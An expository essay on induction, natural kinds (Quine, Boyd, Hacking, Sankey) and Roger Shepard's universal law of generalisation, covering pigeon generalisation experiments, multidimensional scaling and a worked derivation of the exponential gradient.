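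If science has found the right groupings, we can sometimes generalise safely from very little. Hatef cites Hilary Kornblith's example of copper. All copper is alike in its conductivity, so we learn as much from one sample as from a thousand. But scientists arrived at their groupings by induction, which already requires projectible predicates. Hatef tries to avoid this circularity by relying on philosophical arguments that the kinds described by science are real. He concedes that this works only if those arguments do not depend on induction. The best known of them says that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. It infers that the theories are roughly true because that would explain their success so well. But it is hard to see any reason to trust such inferences except that they have worked before, which is an inductive reason.

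Goodman's claim that similarity is too slippery to use has therefore not held up well, since we can make similarity as precise as we like by stating the respects and weights. His fifth stricture has held up much better. A gemmologist can justify expecting the emerald of 2051 to be green, because the metal that colours the stone will still be in it and will absorb the same light. She knows this from studying minerals and light. Noticing that the thousand emeralds were alike would not be enough, because they were equally alike in being grue.

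## Where does a sense of similarity come from, and why would it be reliable?

People sorted things long before gemmologists studied minerals, presumably by what looked alike to them. In his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) asked where this sorting came from and why it has worked as well as it has. Philosophers use "natural kinds" to mean groupings that exist in nature and whose members share many properties, such as tigers or gold. What we learn about some members of a natural kind therefore tends to hold for the rest.

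### A spacing of qualities

An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will later respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine took this to be a commonplace of behavioural psychology, but it presupposes that the animal already treats some stimuli as closer to the red circle than others. He calls this a prior "spacing of qualities". Without it, the animal couldn't form a habit about red circles. The light or the angle always changes a little, so a response tied to the exact original would never occur again, and a response that spread equally to everything wouldn't be specific to red circles.

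To learn from experience that pink is similar to red, an animal would have to generalise from some episodes to others, and for that it would already need a sense of similarity. Every learned sense of similarity therefore depends on an earlier one, so the first must be innate.

The argument is strong, but it shows only that a learner starts with some spacing. That spacing might be crude, and experience might reshape it. The infants who learned to compare cups by their bottoms had presumably reshaped theirs. A blogger discussing Quine in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) suggests that people inherit only dispositions to form standards of similarity, and Quine's argument allows for that.

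It also leaves open whether anything besides a spacing is innate. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, raised this question in his working notes, *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987). Quine supposed that a child has to learn where one apple stops and the next begins. McCarthy thought it likelier that the division of the world into objects is innate, or at least that children have it long before they have language, and that some kinds may be innate too. He noted that "apple" is easier to learn than "yellow", and that children learn colour words late despite their parents' efforts, and concluded that similarities of colour are probably not basic.

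This evidence is weak, because a child may see yellow and red as quite different long before she learns their names. McCarthy mentions work suggesting that the division into colours is innate and only the names have to be learned. Still, his proposal would affect how children generalise. A child who already sees separate apples in a bowl can apply what she learned about one apple to the next, while a child who sees only coloured patches would first have to work out which patches belong together.

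Quine's essay begins with a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A black raven is evidence that all ravens are black. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a green leaf is an instance of the second claim, yet a leaf doesn't seem to be evidence about ravens. Quine answers that a projectible predicate, such as "raven", can have an opposite that is not projectible. McCarthy noted that a baby never faces the puzzle, because it can't formulate the second claim, and he suggested giving a robot a similarly restricted language for its hypotheses.

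### What natural selection can explain

An innate sense of similarity could easily be useless, grouping together things that have nothing else in common. Quine uses natural selection to explain why ours is useful. Creatures that are always wrong in their inductions, he writes, have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before they reproduce.

Suppose that in a certain valley red berries are poisonous and black ones are safe, whatever their shape. Some birds inherit a sense of similarity based mainly on colour, and after one bad berry they avoid red ones. Others inherit one based mainly on shape, so a bad berry teaches them nothing useful, and they eat five poisonous berries in a season. If each poisonous berry kills one bird in ten, 90 per cent of the colour birds survive the season, compared with 59 per cent of the shape birds. If each season's survivors breed once and then die,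 and both sorts leave equally many young, the ratio of colour birds to shape birds grows about 68-fold in ten seasons, even though no bird knows anything about poison.

Quine puts the claim cautiously. He says that insofar as our sense of similarity fits the regularities of nature well enough to give us reasonable success, it is presumably a product of natural selection. He therefore takes the success for granted and offers an explanation of it. (Roger Shepard later relied on a similar evolutionary assumption in explaining his law.)

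Natural selection explains why a sense of similarity is reliable only for the conditions in which the selection took place. If the birds move to a valley where the oblong berries are the poisonous ones, the sense of similarity that protected them will mislead them. Our ancestors gained nothing from sorting isotopes correctly, so natural selection gives us little reason to trust our unaided sense of similarity about isotopes. Selection also favours survival, which is not quite the same as accuracy. If a bird loses one meal by avoiding a good berry but may die from eating a bad one, selection will favour birds that avoid some good berries as well as the bad ones.

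Natural selection cannot favour green over grue, and neither can a record of successful predictions. Birds that sorted berries by a grue-like property would have left just as many descendants so far. Quine's account explains why our spacing of qualities has fitted the world up to now, but expecting the fit to continue still requires Hume's Uniformity Principle.

### From colour to molecules

Quine did not think the innate spacing was good enough for science. "Color is king in our innate quality space," he writes, "but undistinguished in cosmic circles." Like Hatef after him, he thought scientists replace it with other standards. Chemists can compare samples by their molecules, and biologists can compare organisms by their genes or by how recent and how numerous their common ancestors are. In this later sense, Quine says, things are similar to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts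 of the cosmic machine".

Khalidi (2013), in *Naturalizing Kinds*, points out that such standards replace similarity with identity of parts. One organism is genetically more similar to a second than to a third if it shares more alleles (variants of genes) with the second. For example, an animal that matches one relative at 97 of 100 places in its genes and another at 90 is more similar to the first. Goodman showed that counting shared properties fails when every property is included, but counting shared alleles works because genetics limits what can be counted.

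Quine concluded that a mature branch of science no longer needs general notions of similarity and kind, and he called their disappearance an example of "the evolution of unreason into science". Khalidi accepts that exact relations may replace similarity, but he doesn't think that kinds would then disappear. Scientists' resulting categories would still support predictions and explanations, which is what natural kinds are supposed to do. For example, biologists first defined vertebrates as animals with a spinal column. They now define the group mainly by descent from a common ancestor, and include some animals without vertebrae. The category survived because biologists changed their account of what its members share.

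Khalidi also goes back to John Stuart Mill, who in 1843 distinguished natural groupings from artificial ones by whether knowing that something belongs to the group helps to predict its other properties. Linnaeus had classified plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers. Mill objected that plants with the same number have little else in common, so knowing the number hardly helps to predict anything else about them. Everyday groupings can pass this test for everyday purposes, as when a shopper sensibly picks tomatoes by colour, and Quine allowed that innate standards of similarity can coexist with scientific ones.

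### The circle

Biologists support the theory of evolution by inductive reasoning, so if we use the theory to explain why induction works, we are already assuming that it does. Quine saw this and was not troubled by it. He rejected what he called "first philosophy", the attempt, as in Descartes, to secure knowledge on foundations that don't depend on science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* quotes him as saying that reality is to be identified "within science itself, and not in some prior philosophy". On this view, any explanation of how we come to be good at induction has to draw on what we already know.

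Such an explanation is worth having because biologists might have found that the groupings animals inherit bear no relation to food or danger. We would then have had a scientific reason to distrust the habits from which science began. Instead they found a rough fit, which is some evidence that our beliefs are coherent, though it should not persuade someone who doubts induction altogether.

### Causes that hold kinds together

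Natural selection could only have produced a useful spacing if the world contained something for that spacing to match. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, finds this difficulty in John Locke. Locke thought that the observable properties of a substance such as gold depend on minute, invisible parts, and that people draw the boundaries of "gold" themselves. Suppose every sample of gold so far has dissolved in a certain acid because of its hidden structure. We have reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if we have reason to think its structure is similar. If the boundaries of "gold" are arbitrary, we have no such reason, and even a guess that the sample will dissolve would be groundless.

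Boyd argues that many kinds are clusters of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. He calls these *homeostatic property clusters*, after the processes by which a body keeps itself stable. Species are his main example. Tigers breed with one another, which spreads genes among them and gives them much the same anatomy and behaviour. No single property is required, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Some populations are halfway between an old species and a new one and don't clearly belong to either. Boyd thinks a definition that drew a sharp boundary between species would misrepresent evolution.

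According to Boyd, how closely a definition should fit the world depends on whether we want to use the category for prediction and explanation. Biologists can't define "gene" as they please, but the definition of "fish fork" can be almost entirely arbitrary. The definition of being legally married in New York mixes the two, because the law requires both consent, which is a psychological matter, and an officiant with the right credentials.

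Hilary Kornblith used Boyd's account to explain why induction works. According to Sankey's *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited* (2021), Kornblith claimed that the world contains such clusters of properties and that our minds form concepts in a way that is sensitive to them. If properties did not cluster, we could infer nothing about an animal's feet from its bill. Kornblith's argument for the clusters was that nothing else could explain the success of science.

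This inference to the best explanation is a version of the argument that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle, and it is circular in the same way. Stathis Psillos made this objection to a similar account that Sankey had proposed in 1997. Sankey had already borrowed a reply from David Papineau, who distinguished *premise-circular* arguments, which include their conclusion among their premises, from *rule-circular* arguments, which only use the rule they defend. "Induction has worked, so it will go on working" is only rule-circular. But someone who always expects what has failed in the past to succeed next time can defend his rule in the same way, by arguing that it has always failed and so will succeed next time.

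Sankey now prefers another reply, that the kinds themselves make induction reliable and we use the inference only to find out that they do. If all platypuses have webbed feet because of their genes, someone who expects the next one to have them will be right, even if she has never heard of natural kinds. Sankey assumes *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable method produced it, even if the believer can't show that the method is reliable.

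If we accept reliabilism, Sankey's reply succeeds, and it has the merit of allowing that Hume's infant could be justified in avoiding candles. But it shows only that induction is justified if the world contains the right kinds. If we ask, as Hume did, why we should believe that it does, the answer is again the inference to the best explanation. Psillos also objected that the account needs an independent way to tell good inductions from bad ones, but Sankey concentrates on the charge of circularity. Boyd is more willing to accept that we have no such independent test. He holds that judgements about which predicates are projectible always rest on background theories, which new evidence can overturn.

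Sankey also concedes that kinds do not account for some successful inductions, such as our predictions about trams or about a particular potted plant that has always thrived after watering.

### Does "natural kind" name anything?

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking thought the idea of natural kinds had become more trouble than it was worth. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, grants that some classifications are more natural than others, but says "there is no such thing as a natural kind". He means that no well-defined or useful class contains everything philosophers have called a natural kind. Their examples include tigers, lemons, water, multiple sclerosis, the colour yellow and heat, and Hacking asks what heat is supposed to be a kind of.

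Phosphorus, which looks like an easier case, comes in at least ten forms. White phosphorus can catch fire by itself in air, and red phosphorus does not. Someone who wants to store it safely should not generalise from one form to the other, but the difference is irrelevant to someone interested in its atomic number. Philosophers also disagree about which kinds are natural. Species are Boyd's central example of natural kinds, but Brian Ellis, whose theory Sankey adopts, does not count them as natural kinds in the strict sense. Hacking remarks that we generalise about poplars, possums and potatoes as readily as about potassium.

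Like Goodman, Hacking thinks that there are only kinds relevant to some purpose. Sailors and meteorologists sort clouds into types because doing so helps them predict the weather. Kevlar is a patented artificial material, but it is a useful kind for police officers, who want something light that stops bullets.

None of this refutes the idea that a grouping supports predictions when something binds its members' properties together, as interbreeding does for tigers and atomic structure does for gold. Hacking's objection counts against the hope that one theory of natural kinds will explain all successful induction. If he is right, we have to find out in each case what connects the properties. Some more recent philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, suspects that a general theory may be futile and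 proposes studying each kind together with the human aims it serves. *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) keeps the term "natural kind", but holds that which aspects of the world a classification must capture depends on what scientists want it for.

The disagreement matters more in practice when the things classified are people. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomes the theory of clusters but resists extending natural kinds to human ones. People may change their behaviour because of how others classify them, and Hacking thought these "looping effects" prevent stable predictions. Boyd replies that classifying people changes them only through ordinary causes, so their kinds can still be real and useful for prediction. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, also disagrees with Hacking, arguing that some classifications in the human sciences pick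 out biological kinds. This seems best settled one classification at a time, by checking whether predictions that held for one generation still hold for the next.

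## What is Shepard's law, and what problem did it solve?

Quine assumed that a learned response spreads to similar stimuli. Laboratory work on this began with the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who taught dogs to salivate at a sound that came just before food. The dogs also salivated at other sounds, and salivated more when the pitch was closer to the original. Psychologists call the graph of response strength against the difference between the new stimulus and the learned one a *generalisation gradient*. The curve is highest at the learned stimulus and slopes down on either side.

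Psychologists argued for half a century about what produces this slope, but had no general account of its shape. The American psychologist Roger Shepard (1929–2022) offered one by changing the variable on the horizontal axis.

### Is the gradient built in?

Pavlov thought that excitation spreads through the cortex from the place a stimulus affects and weakens as it travels. Clark Hull, a Yale psychologist who tried to describe learning with a system of equations, kept the idea of spreading but dropped most of the neurology. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) he proposed that each reward strengthens the response to the stimulus that was present and also, to a lesser degree, the response to similar stimuli. The strengthening falls off exponentially with distance from the original stimulus, which Hull measured in *just noticeable differences*, the smallest changes that a subject can reliably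 detect.

Karl Lashley and M. Wade rejected this in 1946, arguing that an animal that has only ever heard one tone has learned nothing about pitch. In their view, it responds to other tones because it hasn't noticed that they differ in any way that matters. Its responses form a slope only once it has compared several tones, perhaps during the test itself. If Lashley and Wade were right, an animal that has never compared tones should respond about equally to all of them.

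Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison tested something close to this in 1960. Some of their pigeons pecked for food while a 1,000-hertz tone sounded continuously, and these birds later pecked about equally at every pitch. Other pigeons got food only when the tone was on, and their pecking peaked sharply around 1,000 hertz. Lashley and Wade were right that an animal may need some contrast before pitch guides it. But the birds with the sharp peak had compared the tone only with silence, not with other tones. The contrast probably taught them to attend to the sound, and their response then spread along an ordering of pitches they already had. That fits Quine's argument that a learner must start with some spacing of qualities.

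### Pigeons and coloured lights

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish tested Hull's choice of scale on pigeons in 1956. To measure a gradient fairly, an experimenter has to stop giving rewards during the test, or the bird will learn about the test stimuli too. But a bird that gets no food soon stops pecking. Guttman and Kalish therefore trained their pigeons to peck at a small illuminated disc and rewarded them only now and then, at unpredictable intervals. Pigeons trained this way keep pecking for a long time after the food stops, so the experimenters could measure a whole gradient from each bird.

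Four groups of birds learned to peck at a light of 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres, a range from green to orange. The experimenters then stopped the food, showed the birds many wavelengths in random order, and counted the pecks at each. In every group, pecking was highest near the training wavelength and fell steeply on both sides.

The four gradients looked much alike, but Hull's scale predicted different widths, because pigeons distinguish colours more finely in some parts of the spectrum than in others. On his scale, if a bird notices a change of 5 nanometres around one colour but needs 10 around another, its gradient, drawn against wavelength, should be half as wide around the first. Later studies confirmed some other predictions from Hull's school, such as the *peak shift*, in which birds that have learned to peck at one colour and not at another then peck most at a colour shifted from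 the rewarded one, away from the unrewarded one. But according to Behaviorist Book Club's *The shape of some wavelength generalization gradients*, which reprints a 1961 abstract by the pigeon researcher Donald Blough, there was no evidence that the size of the just noticeable difference was related to the shape of the gradient.

That conclusion was probably too strong. Goldman, Lanson and Rivera cite Emmerton's 1983 summary of work on pigeons' colour vision, which found that generalisation gradients agree closely with direct tests of how well the birds tell hues apart, at least when experimenters measure the gradients in a steady state rather than while the pecking dies out. The gradients of all Blough's birds dropped rapidly at about 540 nanometres, near a boundary that also appears when pigeons match colours. So differences that the birds see easily do affect how far they generalise.

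The 1956 experiment still counts against the idea that generalisation is only a failure to tell things apart, because the birds pecked, though less often, at lights they could distinguish from the training light. Hong (2024), in *Universal law of generalization (1)*, notes that Shepard insisted on this point. Shepard saw generalisation as a cognitive act, a judgement about what an unfamiliar thing is likely to do.

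### Curves with no common shape

In *Experiments in Discrimination*, a 1958 Scientific American article, Guttman and Kalish wrote that their pigeons' rate of pecking "declines in proportion to the difference in wavelength". Hume had used the same phrase about resemblance, but he had no scale for measuring it. Guttman and Kalish used wavelength, a physical scale, and there is no reason why equal steps in wavelength should seem equal to a pigeon.

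Goldman and colleagues describe a 1965 experiment in which training goldfish on a light of 550 nanometres produced an almost symmetrical gradient, while training at 580 nanometres produced a lopsided one that peaked at 560. The experimenters hadn't controlled for brightness, which may account for some of this. Shepard found that the shape of the gradient also changed with the species, the sense and the part of the scale, and that the curve sometimes even turned upwards again. People generalise more between two notes an octave apart than between some notes that are closer in frequency, which was Goodman's objection about middle C. Red and violet lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet they look more alike than red and green do.

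Generalisation curves varied between experiments, and Shepard thought that finding a general law required "a different conception of the problem". A gradient drawn against wavelength combines two relations. The first is between the physical stimulus and the animal's representation of it, which differs between a pigeon's eye and a human ear. The second is between the distance separating two items in that representation and the tendency to generalise from one to the other. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, call these the psychophysical and the psychological problem. The variation between experiments might come entirely from the psychophysical relation, in which case the psychological one could be the same for everybody.

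Newton arranged the hues in a circle, so the two ends of the spectrum meet. If we measure distance on this circle, the upturn in the gradient disappears, because violet is near red. Tones can lie along a vertical helix, with each note directly below the one an octave higher.

### Drawing the map

Shepard needed a way to find these distances without assuming how generalisation depends on them. He had written his doctoral thesis on generalisation at Yale under Carl Hovland, whose experiments with tones Hull had used. His first attempt still relied on such an assumption. In a paper from his time at the Naval Research Laboratory, Shepard (1957) postulated that the probability of confusing two stimuli decays exponentially with the psychological distance between them. The logarithm of a confusion rate then gives a distance, and a statistical method that Warren Torgerson had published in 1952 turns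 a table of distances into a map. Methods of this kind are called *multidimensional scaling*.

The raw data come from an identification experiment. People learn a different arbitrary name for each of several stimuli, say nine tones, and while they are still learning they make mistakes. Let p_ij be the proportion of times they give the name of tone j when they hear tone i. This is not yet a good measure of generalisation, because people may simply be fond of some names. Shepard corrected for that with the formula

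g_ij = √(p_ij p_ji / (p_ii p_jj)).

Suppose people who hear tone 1 name it correctly in 50 per cent of cases and call it tone 2 in 40 per cent. When they hear tone 2, they name it correctly in 80 per cent of cases and call it tone 1 in 16 per cent. The confusions are unequal because people tend to say "2". The formula gives √(0.40 × 0.16 / (0.50 × 0.80)) = 0.4 in both directions. If a preference for a name multiplies the chance of giving it by a fixed factor, and that chance otherwise depends only on how similar the tones are, each factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. A tone compared with itself always scores 1.

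In 1960, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, Shepard began working on a program that would build a map using only the *order* of the g values. If people confuse tones 1 and 2 more than tones 4 and 7, then 1 and 2 should lie closer together. *The analysis of proximities* (Shepard, 1962) describes how to recover the positions of points when the only information about each pair is some unknown function that always rises, or always falls, with the distance between them. The method no longer needed the exponential assumption of 1957. Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, quotes Shepard's recollection that the program first settled on a stable map on 17 March 1961.

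Ranking the distances between items can closely fix their positions. Take three items on a line, with A at 0, C at 1 and B somewhere between them. If B is closer to A than to C, it can be anywhere in the first half of the line. Now add an item D between B and C, and suppose that the six distances, from shortest to longest, are AB, BD, DC, AD, BC and AC. B must now lie in the first third of the line, and D between a half and two thirds of the way along. Each new item adds only one position but many comparisons. With ten items there are 45 distances to rank, and usually no point can move far without changing the order. Doubling every distance leaves the ranking unchanged, so the unit of psychological distance is arbitrary.

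Real data never fit perfectly, and Shepard's colleague Joseph Kruskal supplied a measure of the misfit, which he called *stress*. Suppose that tones 1 and 2 generalise to each other more than tones 3 and 4 do, but the current map wrongly puts the first pair 4 units apart and the second pair only 3. Kruskal's procedure finds the numbers closest to these distances that are in an acceptable order. Here both are 3.5, since ties are allowed, so the squared errors add 0.25 + 0.25 to the stress. The program then shifts all the points slightly to reduce the total, and repeats this until no small shift helps.

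The analyst also has to choose how many dimensions the map will have. With enough dimensions, any ranking fits exactly, so a perfect fit means little if the map has nearly as many dimensions as items. Analysts usually choose the smallest number of dimensions that leaves an acceptably low stress. Finally, they plot each g_ij against the corresponding distance on the finished map.

### Is the result built into the method?

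Shepard inferred the distances from how people generalise, and then used them to explain how people generalise. With a single gradient this would be circular, because stretching the axis can turn any falling curve into any other.

But one map has to fit all the pairs. Suppose three tones lie on a line with B between A and C, and that generalisation is 0.5 between A and B and 0.25 between A and C. If generalisation decays exponentially with distance, as e^(−d), the distances are 0.69 and 1.39. That leaves 0.69 between B and C, so generalisation between them should be 0.5. If it falls along a straight line, as 1 − d, the distances are 0.5 and 0.75. That leaves 0.25 between B and C, so generalisation between them should be 0.75. Measuring generalisation between B and C can therefore show which curve is right. The non-metric program favours neither curve, because it requires only that generalisation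 never increases with distance. It could have produced straight lines, S-shaped curves, or a different curve for every experiment.

In a 1965 chapter, Shepard had applied the same reasoning to gradients on a single physical scale. He looked for a single way to stretch the scale that would give the gradients around different training stimuli the same shape. If a pigeon's pecking falls by the same amount over 10 nanometres in one region and over 20 in another, we can stretch the first region to twice its length, but we must use the same stretched scale for every other bird's gradient.

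### The law of 1987

Shepard published the law in the journal *Science* in 1987, in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*. Plotted against distances from the maps, the gradients all fell steadily, and all were convex, meaning steep near the learned item and flatter further away. (Shepard's own phrase was "concave upward".) They came close to the curve

g(d) = e^(−kd),

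where d is the distance between the two items and k is a positive number that sets how fast generalisation falls. Since the unit of distance is arbitrary, the value of k has no meaning on its own, and the law is about the form of the curve.

Under an exponential curve, each equal step in distance removes the same fraction of the remaining generalisation. If k is 0.2, generalisation falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0.37 at distance 5, 0.14 at distance 10 and 0.05 at distance 15, halving about every 3.5 units. It therefore drops much more over the first five units than over the next five. It never reaches zero, which is what Hume would have expected.

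### Distance when items differ in two ways

The law also covers how to measure distance between items that differ in more than one respect. Here Shepard relied on a distinction between *integral* and *separable* dimensions that the psychologist Wendell Garner had studied at length. The lightness and saturation of a patch of colour are integral, because people see them as a single quality and find it hard to attend to one while ignoring the other. People can easily judge the size of a shape without regard to its tilt, so size and orientation are separable.

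Shepard found that for integral dimensions the distances that best fit the data are Euclidean, the ordinary straight-line distances of school geometry. For separable dimensions the best fit comes from the *city-block* distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension, as a pedestrian must when the streets form a grid. Hong gives the formula that covers both, for two items i and j whose positions on dimension k are x_ik and x_jk:

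d_ij = (Σ_k |x_ik − x_jk|^r)^(1/r).

The distance is Euclidean when r is 2 and city-block when r is 1. An experimenter can run the scaling with several values of r and see which gives the lowest stress.

Suppose someone has learned about an item at (0, 0) and meets another at (3, 4), with k again at 0.2. The Euclidean distance is √(9 + 16), or 5, so generalisation is e^(−1), about 0.37. The city-block distance is 3 + 4, or 7, so generalisation is e^(−1.4), about 0.25. The table adds two new items that differ from the learned one on only one dimension.

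| New item | Euclidean distance | Generalisation | City-block distance | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0.37 | 5 | 0.37 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.37 | 7 | 0.25 |
| (7, 0) | 7 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.25 |

If the dimensions are integral, a difference of 3 on one and 4 on the other is equivalent to a difference of 5 on one alone. If they are separable, it is equivalent to a difference of 7. The items to which people generalise equally therefore form a circle around the learned item if the dimensions are integral, and a diamond if they are separable.

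With city-block distance, the exponential splits into one factor for each dimension. The figure of 0.25 for (3, 4) is e^(−0.6) × e^(−0.8), or 0.55 × 0.45. It is as though the person judged separately how far to generalise over a difference of 3 in size and a difference of 4 in tilt, then multiplied the results. The exponential of a Euclidean distance can't be split this way, because the two differences are squared and added before the square root is taken.

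City-block distance also depends on the choice of axes. Euclidean distance stays the same however the axes are turned, so it does not single out any directions as the real dimensions. But if we turn the axes so that the item at (3, 4) falls on one of them, at (5, 0), its city-block distance from the learned item drops from 7 to 5. When city-block distance fits the data, this is therefore evidence that size and tilt, rather than some mixture of the two, are the respects in which people compare the shapes. Goodman had said that a claim of similarity is empty until someone specifies the respects, and for separable stimuli at least, the pattern of generalisation reveals some of them.

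### How universal, and about what?

Shepard hoped that the law would hold for any organism and any kind of stimulus, and he compared it with the laws of physics. Shepard (2001), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, first published in 1994, credits part of the idea to Einstein, who found that physical laws take the same form for all observers only when stated in the right kind of space-time. Shepard thought that psychological laws might likewise look irregular only because people had stated them in the wrong space. The comparison somewhat overstates how well grounded the psychological law is, because physicists can check intervals of space and time with rulers and clocks, whereas Shepard's distances are derived from the behaviour that the law describes. Those distances are constrained only by the requirement that one map fit all the pairs.

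Shepard also had a theoretical reason to expect the exponential. He considered a learner that knows nothing in advance and has met a single item with an important consequence, such as a berry that made it ill. He derived the exponential by assuming that the item belongs to some region of the space, of unknown size and position, whose members share that consequence.

*Is Generalization General?* (2026) points out that Shepard formulated his law only for one stimulus with one outcome. It quotes his remark that training with different outcomes for different stimuli could mould the gradient into "a wide variety of forms". Peak shift in pigeons is an example. The pigeons had learned which colour brought food and which did not, and they pecked most at a colour they had never seen rewarded.

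## Why would generalisation fall off exponentially?

Hull in 1943 and Shepard in 1957 both assumed an exponential curve without deriving it from anything more basic. By 1987 Shepard had derived it from what a creature could reasonably expect after a single informative experience. When items differ in only one way, the derivation uses only school calculus.

### One good worm

A young bird eats its first worm and finds it good. Worms range from pale to dark, so we can place them along a line in the bird's psychological space. Shepard started from the idea that an object that matters for survival "is never sui generis; it is always a member of a particular class" (1987, quoted in *Concept Formation*). Worms that are good to eat therefore occupy some stretch of the line, which Shepard called a *consequential region*. The bird knows that the region contains the worm it ate, but not where the region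 begins or ends.

Suppose the bird does know the region's size, and it is 20 units. The pale end could lie anywhere from 0 to 20 units paler than the worm, and the bird has no reason to favour any of these positions. The region also includes a second worm 5 units darker if the pale end lies within 15 units of the first, and not otherwise. That range covers 15 of the 20 units, so the chance that the second worm is good is 0.75. For a worm 10 units away the chance is 0.50, and for one 20 units away it is 0. With a known size, then, the gradient is a straight line down to zero.

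The bird doesn't know the size, so it has to average over the possibilities. Larger regions count for more in this average, because a region placed at random on the line is twice as likely to cover the worm if it is twice as long. The chance that a region of size s covers the worm is proportional to s, and the chance that it also covers a worm at distance d is proportional to s − d, or zero if d is larger than s. Let p(s) be the bird's prior density for size s, meaning how plausible it found regions of that size before it ate anything. The probability that the second worm is good is then

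g(d) = ∫ (s − d) p(s) ds / ∫ s p(s) ds,

where the upper integral runs over sizes greater than d and the lower one over all sizes.

Now let p(s) be (1/μ)e^(−s/μ), an exponential density with average size μ. The lower integral is just the average, μ. In the upper one, we can write u for s − d, which takes a factor of e^(−d/μ) outside and leaves the integral for the average again. The upper integral is therefore μe^(−d/μ), and the result is exactly

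g(d) = e^(−d/μ).

This is Shepard's law, with k equal to 1/μ, so how fast generalisation falls depends on how large the creature expects kinds to be. If μ is 10, the probability is 0.61 at distance 5, 0.37 at distance 10 and 0.14 at distance 20. A bird with this expectation is more doubtful about nearby worms than one that knows the region is 20 units long, and less ready to rule out distant ones.

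Hanson and Gluck state the condition differently in *Spherical Units as Dynamic Consequential Regions*, saying that the curve is exactly exponential if the sizes follow an Erlang density, which here is proportional to s·e^(−s/μ). The two conditions agree because the bird's exponential prior becomes an Erlang density once the bird takes into account that larger regions were more likely to cover the worm.

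### How much depends on the prior

Shepard chose the exponential prior because it commits the bird to as little as possible. *Entropy* measures how uninformative a probability distribution is, and of all distributions of sizes with a given average, the exponential has the highest entropy. A bird that thought every size from 0 to 20 equally likely would be assuming more, because it would be certain that no region is longer than 20. The entropy of its prior is 3.0 in natural-logarithm units, compared with 3.3 for an exponential prior with the same average. Shepard and the psychologist In Jae Myung developed the maximum-entropy argument further in 1996.

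This argument takes the average size for granted. It also depends on the scale we use to express ignorance, because a bird maximally ignorant about a region's area, or the logarithm of its length, would start from a different prior on length.

Much of the result holds for other priors. Differentiating g(d) shows that the slope at distance d is minus the probability that the region is longer than d, divided by the average size. That probability never rises as d grows, so any prior with a finite average gives a curve that never steepens with distance. All priors with the same average also give the same slope at d = 0.

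The table compares the case where the bird knows the region's size with three priors under which the average size is 10. For the "many huge regions" prior, the chance that a region is longer than s is 1/(1 + s/20)³.

| Distance | Size known to be 20 | Exponential prior | Sizes up to 20 equally likely | Many huge regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
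| 20 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.11 |

Some of these curves would be hard to tell from an exponential in an experiment. The curve for equally likely sizes stays within about 0.07 of e^(−0.14d), and most experiments are too noisy to detect so small a difference reliably. But the curve in the last column has a much longer tail than any exponential that fits its beginning. Shepard and Kannappan say that any reasonable prior gives an approximately exponential gradient. That is fair if "reasonable" excludes priors that give a lot of weight to very large regions. The gradient is convex even without that restriction.

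Hanson and Gluck replaced the sharp-edged regions with ones in which membership fades with distance from the centre. They tried two profiles, a Gaussian (the bell curve) and a Cauchy curve, which is also bell-shaped but much more spread out at the sides. They averaged by computer over a wide range of positions and widths, all weighted equally. Both profiles gave generalisation gradients close to exponential.

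### What the argument assumes about the space

The derivation treats a region in one dimension as an unbroken stretch. Shepard later wrote that objects of the same basic kind "generally form a connected local region in the space of possible objects". If very pale and very dark worms were good to eat and those in between were poisonous, a bird that had found one pale worm and one dark worm good, and reasoned in Shepard's way, would probably eat a poisonous worm next.

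The argument also assumes that regions do not tend to be longer in one part of the space than in another, or stretched in one direction. If edible kinds were usually narrow among pale worms and broad among dark ones, the gradient should be steeper on the pale side. Shepard and Kannappan suggest that natural selection removes such differences by adjusting how physical stimuli map onto the psychological space. An animal whose ancestors faced narrow kinds of pale worm would see pale shades as further apart. This is plausible, but maps made by scaling can't confirm it. If gradients were steeper at the pale end, scaling would spread out the pale worms until the gradients matched, whatever the cause.

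Shepard used the same idea to explain why separable dimensions fit city-block distance and integral ones fit Euclidean distance. If a region's lengths on two dimensions vary independently, the chance that it covers a new item is a product of one exponential factor for each dimension, as city-block distance requires. If regions that are long on one dimension tend to be long on the other, the two differences together count for less than their sum. For example, if all regions are squares and their sides have an exponential prior with an average of 10, an item that differs by 3 on one dimension and 4 on the other is as likely to share the consequence as one that differs by about 6.2 on a single dimension. That lies between the Euclidean distance of 5 and the city-block distance of 7. Shepard proposed that integral dimensions, such as lightness and saturation, are those on which the lengths of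 regions tend to increase together.

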